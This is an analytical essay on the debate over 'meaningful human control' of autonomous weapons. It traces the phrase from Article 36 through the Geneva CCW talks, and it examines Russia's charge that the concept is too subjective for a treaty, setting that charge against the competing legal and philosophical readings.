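# Why meaningful human control is criticised as too subjective for a treaty on autonomous weapons

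## What meaningful human control is and why a treaty was to be built on it

Meaningful human control is a proposed legal requirement for weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. It would require people to keep substantive rather than nominal control over the use of force. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, and within a few years it was central to a campaign for an international treaty. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. A recurring objection, made chiefly by Russia, is that the degree of control is a subjective judgement and so cannot be the basis for a legal rule.

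### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses this definition, as do many states according to ICRC (2026). In UN documents the usual term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

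Such a weapon uses a target profile, a general description of a target in terms its sensors can detect, such as the heat of a tank engine or the speed and course of an incoming missile. Once activated, the weapon scans its surroundings and strikes when it detects something that matches the profile. The person who activates the weapon has decided what kind of target it will attack and roughly where it will search. According to the ICRC, that person does not choose or know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike.

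Weapons like this have existed for decades. Phalanx, a gun that many navies mount on their warships, tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them in their last seconds of flight, when no sailor could approve each shot in time. The crew decides when to switch the gun on, sets the rules for its use, watches it work and can turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems like this, and found that the systems had raised few questions about their legality. These systems don't need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC notes that most air-defence systems run on simple rule-based software.

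The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, operates over a much larger space. It flies to an area and circles there until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the radar and explodes, without anyone approving that particular target. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the Harpy among the few deployed weapons that move about and attack without such approval. The paper also repeats Scharre's question about why so few countries had deployed weapons of this type when the technology was fairly easy to get.

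Phalanx and the Harpy both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the Harpy troubles people more, mostly because its operators know less about what it will encounter and can do less to stop it. A ship's crew can see roughly what the Phalanx is detecting and can reach a switch to turn it off. Whoever launches a loitering munition like the Harpy over a wide area has to trust that nothing unforeseen will turn up there and match its target profile.

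### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, covers these weapons as it covers all others. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions obliges those who plan an attack to verify the target, to choose their means with civilians in mind, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out otherwise. States also have a duty of weapons review, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions: before adopting a new weapon they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or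 all circumstances. (The campaign organisation shares its name with this article, which is a lasting source of confusion.)

None of these rules mentions human control, but Richard Moyes, writing for Article 36 (2016), argued that they presuppose it. The duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. They must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time, and they must be able to cancel the attack. On his reading, the law therefore requires a human judgement for each attack, however capable the machine is.

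Moyes saw that the weak point is the word "attack". One attack may involve several shots at several objects, and the law sets no practical limit on how far apart in space or time they may be. If a weapon can patrol a province for a week, its owner could describe the whole week as a single attack, make one legal assessment at the start, and claim to have complied. Moyes feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack until the human judgement was too broad to address anything specific. He also doubted that national weapons reviews would be enough, because reviewers would be testing a weapon against rules whose key term the weapon itself was loosening. This is why the full demand is for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*. Moyes made a good case that existing law has a gap, but he did not settle how large an attack may be, and he conceded that the law as it stands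 places no very narrow limit on what an autonomous weapon may do.

### The forum in Geneva

Talks on a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has a general framework and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, pointed out in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that more protocols can be added. In 2013, Kane had pressed governments to move the subject out of the UN's human rights committee, where the investigator Christof Heyns had raised it in a report, and treat it as a disarmament issue. Sixteen countries spoke in favour of using the CCW.

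The convention's 128 parties include [all the major military powers], as the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands stressed in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The drawback of choosing this forum is that the parties decide by consensus. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Informal meetings of experts ran from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met every year since 2017 and, despite its name, is open to every party. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces its output from a set of guiding principles to the "rolling text", the Chair's evolving draft of elements for an instrument. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so one determined state can block wording that a large majority supports. In *98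 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted that many governments on its side at the convention's review conference in November 2026, but the conference ended without a commitment to binding rules.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system could properly assess the principles of international humanitarian law.

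Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared the pledge with the doctrine note and asked what the pledge excluded. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters. If setting parameters counts as control, then every weapon is under human control, and the minister had promised nothing. The word "meaningful" was meant to close that loophole. For control to be meaningful, the organisation wrote, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for selecting a given object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the result. The organisation released the paper on 23 April 2013, while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as it announced in *Campaigners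 say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

Three years later Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff boiled the reasoning down to two premises, in a briefing for delegates in Geneva, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016):

- People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
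- A human who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

Almost nobody disputes that force without any control is unacceptable, so this premise rules out very little. Article 36 (2014) thought it unlikely that any state would defend a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting back.

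A person who presses the button that fires a weapon does not necessarily have meaningful control over it. This point goes back at least to Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013). Horowitz and Scharre illustrate it with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time. A human fires every shot, but a wire between the bulb and the weapon would do the job equally well, because the person doesn't know what the light means and so never has a reason not to press the button. Militaries often describe control by asking whether a person is "in the loop", meaning that the weapon cannot fire without a human step. The example shows that this test is too weak, since the person in the room passes it.

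Roff and Moyes concluded from the two premises that some control is necessary and that it must be substantial, and they called this threshold "meaningful". But the premises describe only cases that fall below it. Horowitz and Scharre describe the opposite extreme, a soldier who kills with a sword or bare hands, whose control nobody would question. Nearly every modern weapon falls somewhere in between, far from both extremes, and the premises don't cover those cases.

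### Why "meaningful" stayed open

Roff and Moyes deliberately left "meaningful" for states to define, and called the concept "a space for discussion and negotiation". They proposed four headings for the discussion: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They left governments to decide how much of each would be enough, and acknowledged that the choice would be political and that states would consider their wider interests in making it.

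Moyes thought that critics who called "meaningful" vague had missed the point. Article 36 was willing to consider "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead, since each would be just as vague until somebody specified the control it required. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it was general and because it suggested human meaning more than administrative procedure. His argument is a fair answer to critics who only want a better adjective, but it does not address the doubt that states will ever agree on what control to require.

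There was a practical reason to define the treaty by human control rather than by a list of forbidden machines. Such a list would have to describe technology that did not yet exist. The GGE ran into this difficulty itself. In the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the delegations observed that autonomy is a spectrum and that people's understanding of it shifts as technology advances. A requirement about people would not go out of date so quickly, so Article 36 wanted states to accept the principle first and work out the details later. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), it told the first Geneva meeting that the treaty it had in mind would create a positive obligation of meaningful human control over individual attacks and thereby prohibit any weapon that operated without it. The whole treaty would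 then depend on the word "meaningful", because a weapon would be banned if human control over its attacks was not meaningful.

The concept's openness attracted support. According to UNIDIR, many states at the 2014 meeting welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others wanted it developed and studied further. UNIDIR credited the concept's appeal partly to its plain language, which let governments and publics join the debate without technical expertise. Human Rights Watch (2016) saw agreement emerging that the concept should be central to the talks. The phrase was still in use ten years later, when the Red Cross put it in the headline of its appeal to the review conference (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

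But supporters did not all mean the same thing. Horowitz and Scharre found that some saw meaningful human control as a design principle that helps weapons comply with existing law, and others as a new legal requirement on top of that law. Supporters also differed over how much information control requires. Article 36 asked for "adequate" information, whereas the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, demanded in 2014 that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have been using weapons without a complete, up-to-the-minute picture of the target area since at least the catapult. UNIDIR noticed that some people thought control required an operator to take every decision to attack, while others thought a well-designed system that behaves reliably and predictably was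 enough. The Harpy fails if an operator must approve each target, but it may well pass if reliable design is enough.

Disagreement of this kind does little harm in a seminar or at an early diplomatic meeting, where a shared phrase gives people a starting point for debate. UNIDIR was generally sympathetic to the concept, but noted as early as 2014 that "meaningful" is "inherently subjective", because individuals attach different meanings to the same facts. It did not think a precise definition was necessarily required, and pointed to other undefined terms in the law of war. But it thought that before states could make such control a norm, they would need a shared understanding of how to operationalise it, that is, to turn it into criteria that different people can apply with the same result. Horowitz and Scharre warned more bluntly that without a clear definition the phrase risked being "only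 a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It was therefore unclear whether a phrase that had gained support because it was open to interpretation could also serve as treaty language.

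## What Russia objects to, in its own words

In 2017, when the Group of Governmental Experts began its work, Russia acknowledged in writing that the concept of meaningful human control might be useful to the discussion. Within two years, its delegates were calling the concept subjective and warning that states could misuse it. Russia has held that position since, in short papers and in speeches, and some of the best-known wording comes from the speeches.

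### How the objection developed

The first doubts appear in the Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a working paper for the April 2018 session. Most of it concerns the definition of LAWS. Human control comes up in a paragraph about highly automated weapons already in service, which Russia considered effective and lawful and did not want the group to treat as LAWS. States should "rely on their own standards" here, Russia argued, and attempts to set universal parameters for "significant" human control "can hardly give practical results". It found it "doubtful", for example, that anyone could develop criteria for a due level of significance. ("Significant" stands for "meaningful" here. Russian delegates later used the two words side by side.)

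Russia was making a fairly cautious forecast about negotiations, not arguing that criteria were impossible in principle. It did not examine any criteria that others had proposed, such as the four headings Roff and Moyes had put to delegates two years earlier. Elsewhere in the paper, it raised a separate worry that a definition of LAWS might sort weapons into "bad" and "good" according to "the political preferences of a particular group of States".

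In 2019 Russian delegates raised the same worry about human control. One told the group in March that any finding about the level of "meaningfulness" or "significance" would be "purely subjective". The delegate said some could turn the concept into "an instrument for the implementation of narrowly focused national interests". In November Russia added that meaningful human control and the "degree of human involvement" rested on "purely subjective assessments" and had nothing to do with law. It repeated the warning about national interests in August 2021.

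Delegates made all these remarks aloud, and the UN's audio recordings preserve their wording. Russia did not use the word "subjective" in its 2018 paper, or in its 2021, 2024 and 2025 submissions, where its complaint is about law and politics. A speech commits a government less firmly than a paper does, but Russian delegates have used the word over so many years that it is clearly part of the country's position.

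Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, dated 27 September 2021, dismissed "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement" as concepts "generally not relevant to the law" that risked "politicizing the discussion". A Russian delegate argued the same day that states must decide for themselves how to determine human control, because they and their citizens bear full responsibility for developing and using the technology.

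Russia does not define "politicizing", but it seems to use the word to mean singling out particular countries and their weapons in the forum. In its papers, this complaint appears alongside the one about "bad" and "good" weapons. A Russian delegate used the word again when the group opened its last session on 31 August 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate warned that Russia would accept the rules on the participation of non-governmental organisations only as long as those organisations did not politicise the work or, worse, make accusations against states.

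In 2024 Russia told the UN Secretary-General that the two concepts "have no general relation to law" and only politicise discussions. A year later, in a submission on military AI, it repeated the sentence and extended the objection to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" and to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is the Geneva compromise wording with "control" and "judgement" swapped.

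Russia therefore objects to the compromise as much as to the original. It repeated its objection on 28 May 2025, when the group met online to discuss the compromise term. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records Russia's view that the term had no general relation to international law and that its subjective nature left it open to different interpretations. Dropping the word "meaningful" did not satisfy Russia, which supports Moyes's view that a different adjective would settle nothing by itself.

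The fullest written version of the argument is in a June 2026 paper on military AI, in which Russia attacked a different concept, "responsible application", which a series of international summits has promoted. Russia wrote that standards of responsible use are "subjective in nature" and do not make clear "who determines, and by what criteria" whether a state's conduct is responsible. It answered that a certain group of leading countries would decide, keeping complete freedom of action for themselves while holding back the technology in countries they consider "undesirable".

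Both questions apply just as well to meaningful human control, and Russia had put the two phrases in much the same class a year earlier. Applying them to that phrase is still an inference, though, because Russia did not mention meaningful human control in the June paper and supported human control there.

### What Russia did in 2026

Russia sounded more accommodating by the last session of the expert group. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate on 3 September 2026 called the Chair's revised draft "another step in the right direction", with some points still to fix.

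The Washington Post reported on the final day of the talks that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the deletion of several safeguards, according to a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The deleted passages required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, asked users to consider ethics, and provided for a human review of targets identified by AI before a strike. Much of the negotiating took place out of public view, including one meeting behind closed doors with the UN's cameras off. Russia had included predictability and reliability in the list of non-legal terms it submitted in 2025, so the deletions fit its stated position, whatever reasons its diplomats gave in the room.

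The group then adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result the following week to a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements he listed included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Russia had thus joined a consensus on a text that requires human control in common terms.

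That concession was limited, because the elements are not binding and leave open what kind of instrument might follow. Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the references to control and human judgement to set no new legal standard. At the preparatory meeting, Russia welcomed the report, hoped that the review conference would endorse it, and said its position on regulation was "unchanged". It called human control important for compliance with the law and repeated that states should decide on the forms and methods of that control.

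By the review conference in November, the dispute was over whether to negotiate rules at all. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a final night on which the majority offered weaker and weaker mandates. At about two in the morning, the proposed text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. None of the disputed words concerns the degree of human control.

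### What Russia accepts

Russia accepts that weapons need human control. It wrote in 2018 that it did "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine", and in 2021 that this need holds however advanced the weapon is. In 2024 it described human control as an "important constrainer". It added that weapons must be designed so that a human operator or a higher-level control system can intervene to change what they are doing, including by switching them off.

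Russia also accepts that a person is responsible for the result, namely the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. That official needs adequate knowledge of how the system works and must decide whether using it is advisable. In the 2018 paper, Russia expected commanders who set a mission to assess the likely danger to civilians and take all possible steps to prevent losses. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reduces the Russian position to two propositions, that humans remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides how to exercise that accountability.

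Russia adds that control need not be direct and can work through measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all accept that human control needs to be part of the Geneva text, but according to Varella, they also told the May 2025 meeting that the law does not always require direct control. Russia and many supporters of the concept are closer than their speeches suggest on how a person might control a weapon that selects its own targets.

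It is harder to say how much human control Russia's position requires. In 2018 it said that a human gives the machine its targeting functions "through certain algorithms", and that no autonomous system can work "without a human behind it". If that counts as control, Russia's assurance has the same loophole that Article 36 found in Lord Astor's promise to the House of Lords. Russia later required an override, which closes part of the loophole, but its wording lets "the upper-level control system" intervene in place of the operator and doesn't specify that a person must run that system.

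Russia also uses words of degree to describe its own approach. The 2018 paper expresses doubts about a due level of significance, but ends with a call to "maintain a due level of human control". In 2021 Russia argued that direct operation was not the only way to ensure "effective human control", one paragraph before it dismissed "meaningful human control" as irrelevant to the law. "Effective" is one of the adjectives that Article 36 had offered as a substitute for "meaningful". In 2025 Russia named greater reliability as a means of control, and a few lines later rejected "reliability" as a term for international discussion. Presumably Russia does not think these words are empty. It uses them when the state that owns the weapon will apply them, but resists making them a common standard.

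### The argument in steps

No single Russian document contains the whole argument, but the statements fit together as follows:

1. No agreed criteria fix how much human control is enough.
2. Any finding that a weapon has too little control therefore rests on the judgement of whoever makes the finding.
3. Those who make such findings will judge by their national interests.
4. The required degree of control is not a category of existing law.

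Russia concludes that the concept does not belong in a treaty, and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

The first two steps belong together, because without a fixed threshold two honest assessors can reach different verdicts on the same weapon, and neither can show the other to be wrong. This holds only while the criteria are missing. In 2018 Russia predicted, with little argument, that nobody would find them. Supporters answered in May 2025 that finding them was the purpose of the talks. Brazil acknowledged that delegations understood control and judgement differently and thought it was the delegations' job to bring clarity. Article 36 described the contested terms as an "overarching shorthand" that more specific obligations would have to spell out. The United States replied that such a shorthand would only add to the confusion.

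Russia's claim about national interest is about how governments behave. In 2019 Russia said that the concept *could* become an instrument. That possibility alone does not support the conclusion, because governments can bend almost any rule in their favour. Russia's papers contain no example of a state misusing the concept, although no such treaty exists that could have provided one.

Few dispute the claim that meaningful human control is not a legal category today. The United Kingdom and Australia both supported the compromise wording in May 2025, yet both agreed that existing law does not separately require human control. They see it as a means of complying with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Austria argued that new technology calls for a new concept, and that it is states' job to introduce new concepts, as they did in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Austria's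 argument is stronger. Because the term is missing from current law, a treaty containing it would add something, and if terms were excluded for being new, treaties could only repeat existing law.

Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient, and its papers rely on this argument more than on the charge of subjectivity. In 2021 the Russian Federation first made this argument, then rejected a binding instrument, and discussed meaningful human control only seven paragraphs later. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explained Russia's vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that November, again relied on the sufficiency of existing law and did not mention human control. A precise definition of control would answer the charge of subjectivity, but it would probably not win Russia's consent to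 a treaty.

### If each state decides for itself

The last step in Russia's argument, from the faults of the concept to national discretion, is the weakest. The loitering munition from the previous section illustrates Russia's complaint. Suppose a government wants to send a Harpy to search a wide area for several hours, and considers the limits on target type and flight time to be enough control. A second government holds that nobody controls a weapon when nobody knows what it is about to hit. If a treaty required meaningful human control but gave no criteria, whether this use was allowed would depend on which of the two governments judged it.

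If each state decides for itself, the first government approves its own Harpy, though the second would have refused to launch it. National discretion removes this disagreement from the treaty without reducing it, because the judgement still depends on which government makes it.

Leaving the assessment to each state's discretion does not remove the problem of national interest. A government at war that assesses its own weapon has at least as much at stake as a rival assessing it from outside. The owner will tend to be lenient and the rival harsh, but if self-interest disqualifies the rival as a judge, it seems to disqualify the owner too.

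Governments on both sides of the treaty debate have warned against variation between states. Varella reported that in May 2025 the United States, which opposes the compromise term, warned that states would apply it subjectively, each following its own policies. The American delegation wanted the group to spell out the existing legal requirements and specific measures for meeting them. Austria, which wants a treaty, warned the preparatory meeting in September 2026 against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia shares the American complaint about different interpretations, but its own remedy would make those differences permanent.

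Russia's June 2026 paper contains a similar tension. Russia wrote that a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing law works in practice for military AI is a "necessary precondition" for states to fulfil their obligations. A few pages later, it left each state to decide the specific forms of human control. Russia could reconcile the two positions by treating the law as common to all states and control as only one way of obeying it. But a unified understanding of how the law works in practice would still have to cover cases in which a commander has too little control over a weapon to obey the law.

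Russia could give a better reply than the one it spells out in its papers. It could accept that somebody always has to judge how much control is enough, and that the judgement will vary, but object to governments judging others and presenting the result as law. A state that sets its own standard is at least open about whose standard it is, and doesn't impose its judgement on anybody else. This fits the June paper well, where the grievance is that some countries are "imposing" their rules on the rest. It also fits the reason the Russian delegate gave in September 2021. If a state bears the responsibility for what its weapons do, it has some claim to choose how to control them.

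The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would still bind such a state. Russia's model for this arrangement is the duty to review weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The article does not prescribe how states must carry out their reviews or oblige them to publish the results. In the June paper Russia praised this as a "flexible and effective approach" that respects national circumstances.

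The reply shows that Russia is not plainly inconsistent, but discretion over the forms of human control is no reason to keep the requirement out of a treaty. Weapons review, the model the reply relies on, is itself a treaty obligation. States agreed to a common duty and kept the choice of method for themselves. They could do the same with human control by writing the requirement into a treaty and leaving the forms to each party.

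Russia could fairly object that the two cases differ. A reviewer under Article 36 has to answer a definite question, which is whether the weapon would break existing law. A bare duty of "meaningful" control gives the reviewer no comparable question, so a state could declare almost any arrangement sufficient. That is a reason to specify what the duty requires. It does not support national discretion, which lets a state do the same thing without any duty at all.

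A state that decides how much control its weapons need also imposes its judgement on the people in the area where it uses them, most of whom had no part in the decision. The claim that discretion imposes nobody's judgement on others is therefore true only among governments at a conference.

The Lieber Institute analysis describes Russian drones in Ukraine that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the operator steer or abort the attack until the end despite electronic jamming. These drones would meet almost any standard of human control, yet Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. According to the same analysis, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than the year before. Existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and a requirement of human control would not have prevented these. In this respect, Russia is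 right that control and lawfulness are different things. But Russia's conduct also makes it hard to accept a state's own assurance that its forms of control are good enough.

Criteria that everybody could apply in the same way would address the complaint that nobody can measure meaningful human control, but they would probably not satisfy Russia. They would make it easier for outsiders to judge Russian weapons, which Russia objects to in its reply. Russia called universal parameters for control impractical in 2018, and in 2021 and 2024 it rejected a common procedure for weapons reviews as unnecessary. In May 2025, South Korea complained that the compromise term was open to too many interpretations and proposed a footnote or a one-page explanation of what it meant. At the same meeting, Russia asked for the forms of control to remain at the discretion of states.

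## Four things "subjective" can mean

At the 2015 expert meeting in Geneva, several governments doubted that the concept of meaningful human control added anything and found it "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the meeting report quoted in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016). The philosopher Devitt wrote in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that fixing the limits of "meaningful" is "subjective, complex, pluralistic and ambiguous". Lists like these combine complaints that have different causes and need different remedies.

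An everyday rule makes it easier to tell them apart. Suppose a town requires "adequate supervision" at its swimming pool. Somebody who calls this rule subjective could mean any of four things:

- The rule is undefined. Nobody has settled whether supervision means watching the swimmers or just being in the building, so people who use the same words are applying different rules.
- The rule is vague. Everyone agrees that it means watching the swimmers. A lifeguard who never looks up clearly fails and one who never looks away clearly passes, but the rule gives no answer for a lifeguard who looks up every thirty seconds, even if all the facts are known.
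- The rule depends on context. It demands more on a crowded afternoon than on a quiet morning, although on any particular day the demand may be perfectly definite.
- The rule depends on the judge. Two people accept the same definition and the same facts, and still reach different verdicts because of who they are. The owner, who pays the wages, thinks one lifeguard is enough, and the parents don't.

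If the rule is undefined, the town has to choose a definition. If it is vague, the town can either draw a somewhat arbitrary line, such as one lifeguard for every thirty swimmers, or leave doubtful cases to somebody's discretion. Dependence on context is not a fault, though it helps to list the conditions that raise the requirement. The owner and the parents already agree on the definition, so a better one would not end their quarrel. They need something else, such as an independent inspector or a duty to give reasons.

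Russia charges that states will bend the concept to their national interests. This is a charge of bias, and it requires the verdict to depend on who is judging. Two inspectors who disagree about the thirty-second lifeguard may differ at random, with no interest at stake, and inspectors who apply a rule that varies with context may agree about every day of the year. Undefined and vague rules do make it easier for a biased judge to reach the verdict they want, which is probably why people treat the complaints as one, but that doesn't show that any judge does so. Even a verdict that depends on the judge is not necessarily biased, since one honest inspector can be more cautious than another.

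### What the three words leave open

Meaningful human control is undefined. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse it. State X thinks an informed person must approve each of the weapon's actions. State Y thinks it is enough for an operator to watch the weapon and be able to veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming provides enough control. All three could sign the same treaty and sincerely comply with it while following different rules. States can disagree about what "meaningful", "human" or "control" means.

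"Meaningful" raises the question of what the control is for. Horowitz and Scharre found three concerns behind the demand for meaningful human control: that somebody should be accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target, that people should remain morally responsible for killing, and that weapons should not run out of control when they malfunction. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also started from the objections to autonomous weapons. Their list, which partly overlaps with the first, says that control should secure compliance with the law of war, prevent gaps in accountability and respect human dignity.

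These purposes can lead to opposite judgements about the same weapon. Suppose a named officer launches a well-tested Harpy against a coast where the enemy has air-defence radars. The officer can answer for the launch, and the weapon behaves as its designers intended, so control looks sufficient for accountability and safety. But nobody decided that the crew of this particular radar should die, so someone who wants control for the sake of human dignity will say that control was missing.

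Accountability is also hard to secure. Horowitz and Scharre point to the Iraq war in 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. They fear cases like this, in which the weapon picks the wrong target and nobody is held responsible. Crootof doubts that human control would solve the problem. An informed and well-trained operator might launch a thoroughly tested weapon that then does something terrible and unforeseen. Criminal liability for war crimes requires wilful action, and nobody in this case would have acted wilfully. Crootof proposes covering such cases with a separate system of compensation, which she calls "war torts".

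The word "human" doesn't specify who has to be in control. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre consider all of these decisions meaningful. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* describes a strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants and the public asks only whether the operator had control. The article calls this the wrong question because designers and the planner who sent the weapon there also made decisions that mattered.

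The fullest example comes from Merel Ekelhof, who complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". In an earlier version for the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot's routine mission to bomb a military compound. Before take-off, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander approve the target and estimate that the risk to civilians is low. The pilot flies to within range at night, in heavy rain and thick cloud. The bomb's computer indicates when to release it, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to its coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the target, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

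Ekelhof shows that one can argue either way about whether this pilot exercises control. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue looks like the empty gesture that Roff and Moyes refused to call control. But the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and has reason to trust the people who checked it. Ekelhof's own answer is that control is distributed across the people who choose, check and strike the target, so it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting decisions. Two observers who disagree about the pilot could well agree about the organisation, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from not saying which human they meant, rather than from personal judgement.

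Distributing control carries a risk that everyone involved may assume somebody else did the checking. Horowitz and Scharre allow people to rely on one another's decisions but not to trust them blindly, and hold each person accountable for their own part. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, objects that the debate's idea of a "meaningful human" leaves out the people most likely to live where these weapons are used, who have no say over how the weapons operate. Even Ekelhof's wider group, which includes the whole chain of command, excludes them.

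"Control" can refer to the weapon, the attack or its effects. An artillery crew shelling a fort cannot redirect a shell in flight, but it controls the effects fairly well because it knows where the shell will land and what is there. Someone with a recall switch for a loitering munition is in nearly the reverse position if the video link doesn't show who is near the target, because they can call the weapon back but can't see whom it might harm. Crootof divides an attack further, into why someone is a target, how force is used, who is harmed, and when and where, and notes that people might control each to a different degree.

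Roff and Moyes left open how far in distance or time a person may be from the act and still control it. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that Moyes's original argument did not require physical control over the weapon. It treats human control broadly, as the set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. On this reading, doctrine and procedure count as control. The European Society of International Law (ESIL), in *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, considers the most extreme possibility, State Z's view that programming alone might be enough. Whether it is enough depends almost entirely on what one thinks a person has to control.

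Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to replace these loose readings with a theory. They borrowed the idea of "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will, where it means the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for an action. Being in the loop is not enough for guidance control, because a person there may be able to influence only the least important parts of the process, or may not be psychologically able to respond in the circumstances.

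The two philosophers set two necessary conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. These conditions define much of what the phrase leaves open. Under them, the purpose of control is moral responsibility, and the responsible human can be someone other than the operator. But assessors still have to decide which moral reasons are relevant and how well the system responds to them, and they may disagree about both.

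### Hard cases

The same control over a weapon can be enough in one place and too little in another. For example, a crew might use the same settings for two flights of a loitering munition that looks for a radar signal. The first flight searches open sea, far from any shipping lane, where there are no bystanders and hardly anything except an enemy warship would emit the signal. Limits on area and flight time may be all the control the crew needs. The second flight searches a city, where the radar may stand next to a block of flats and the people near it change from minute to minute. Those limits are not enough there, because somebody would also have to look at the target shortly before the strike.

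The difference comes from context. Horowitz and Scharre argue that any usable definition must allow for context, because a rule written for soldiers storming a building would make little sense for aircraft attacking enemy formations. A treaty could list the circumstances that require more human control, such as the presence of civilians or a fast-changing scene. A Russian officer and an Austrian officer could still agree about both flights in the example.

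An operator with only seconds to veto an attack is a harder case. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 ICRC blog post, Elke Schwarz doubts that such a veto means much. People under pressure reason quickly and automatically, so they overlook ambiguity and missing evidence. They also tend to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Schwarz thinks an operator can hardly control a fast defensive system like Phalanx once it is on.

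Horowitz and Scharre reach the opposite conclusion about similar cases. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, relying entirely on information from sensors and computers. They still find that the pilot has meaningful control, because the pilot knows the weapon and the situation and makes a judgement from the sensor data. With Phalanx, they find that the crew exercises control by preparing and supervising the system, not by deciding on each shot.

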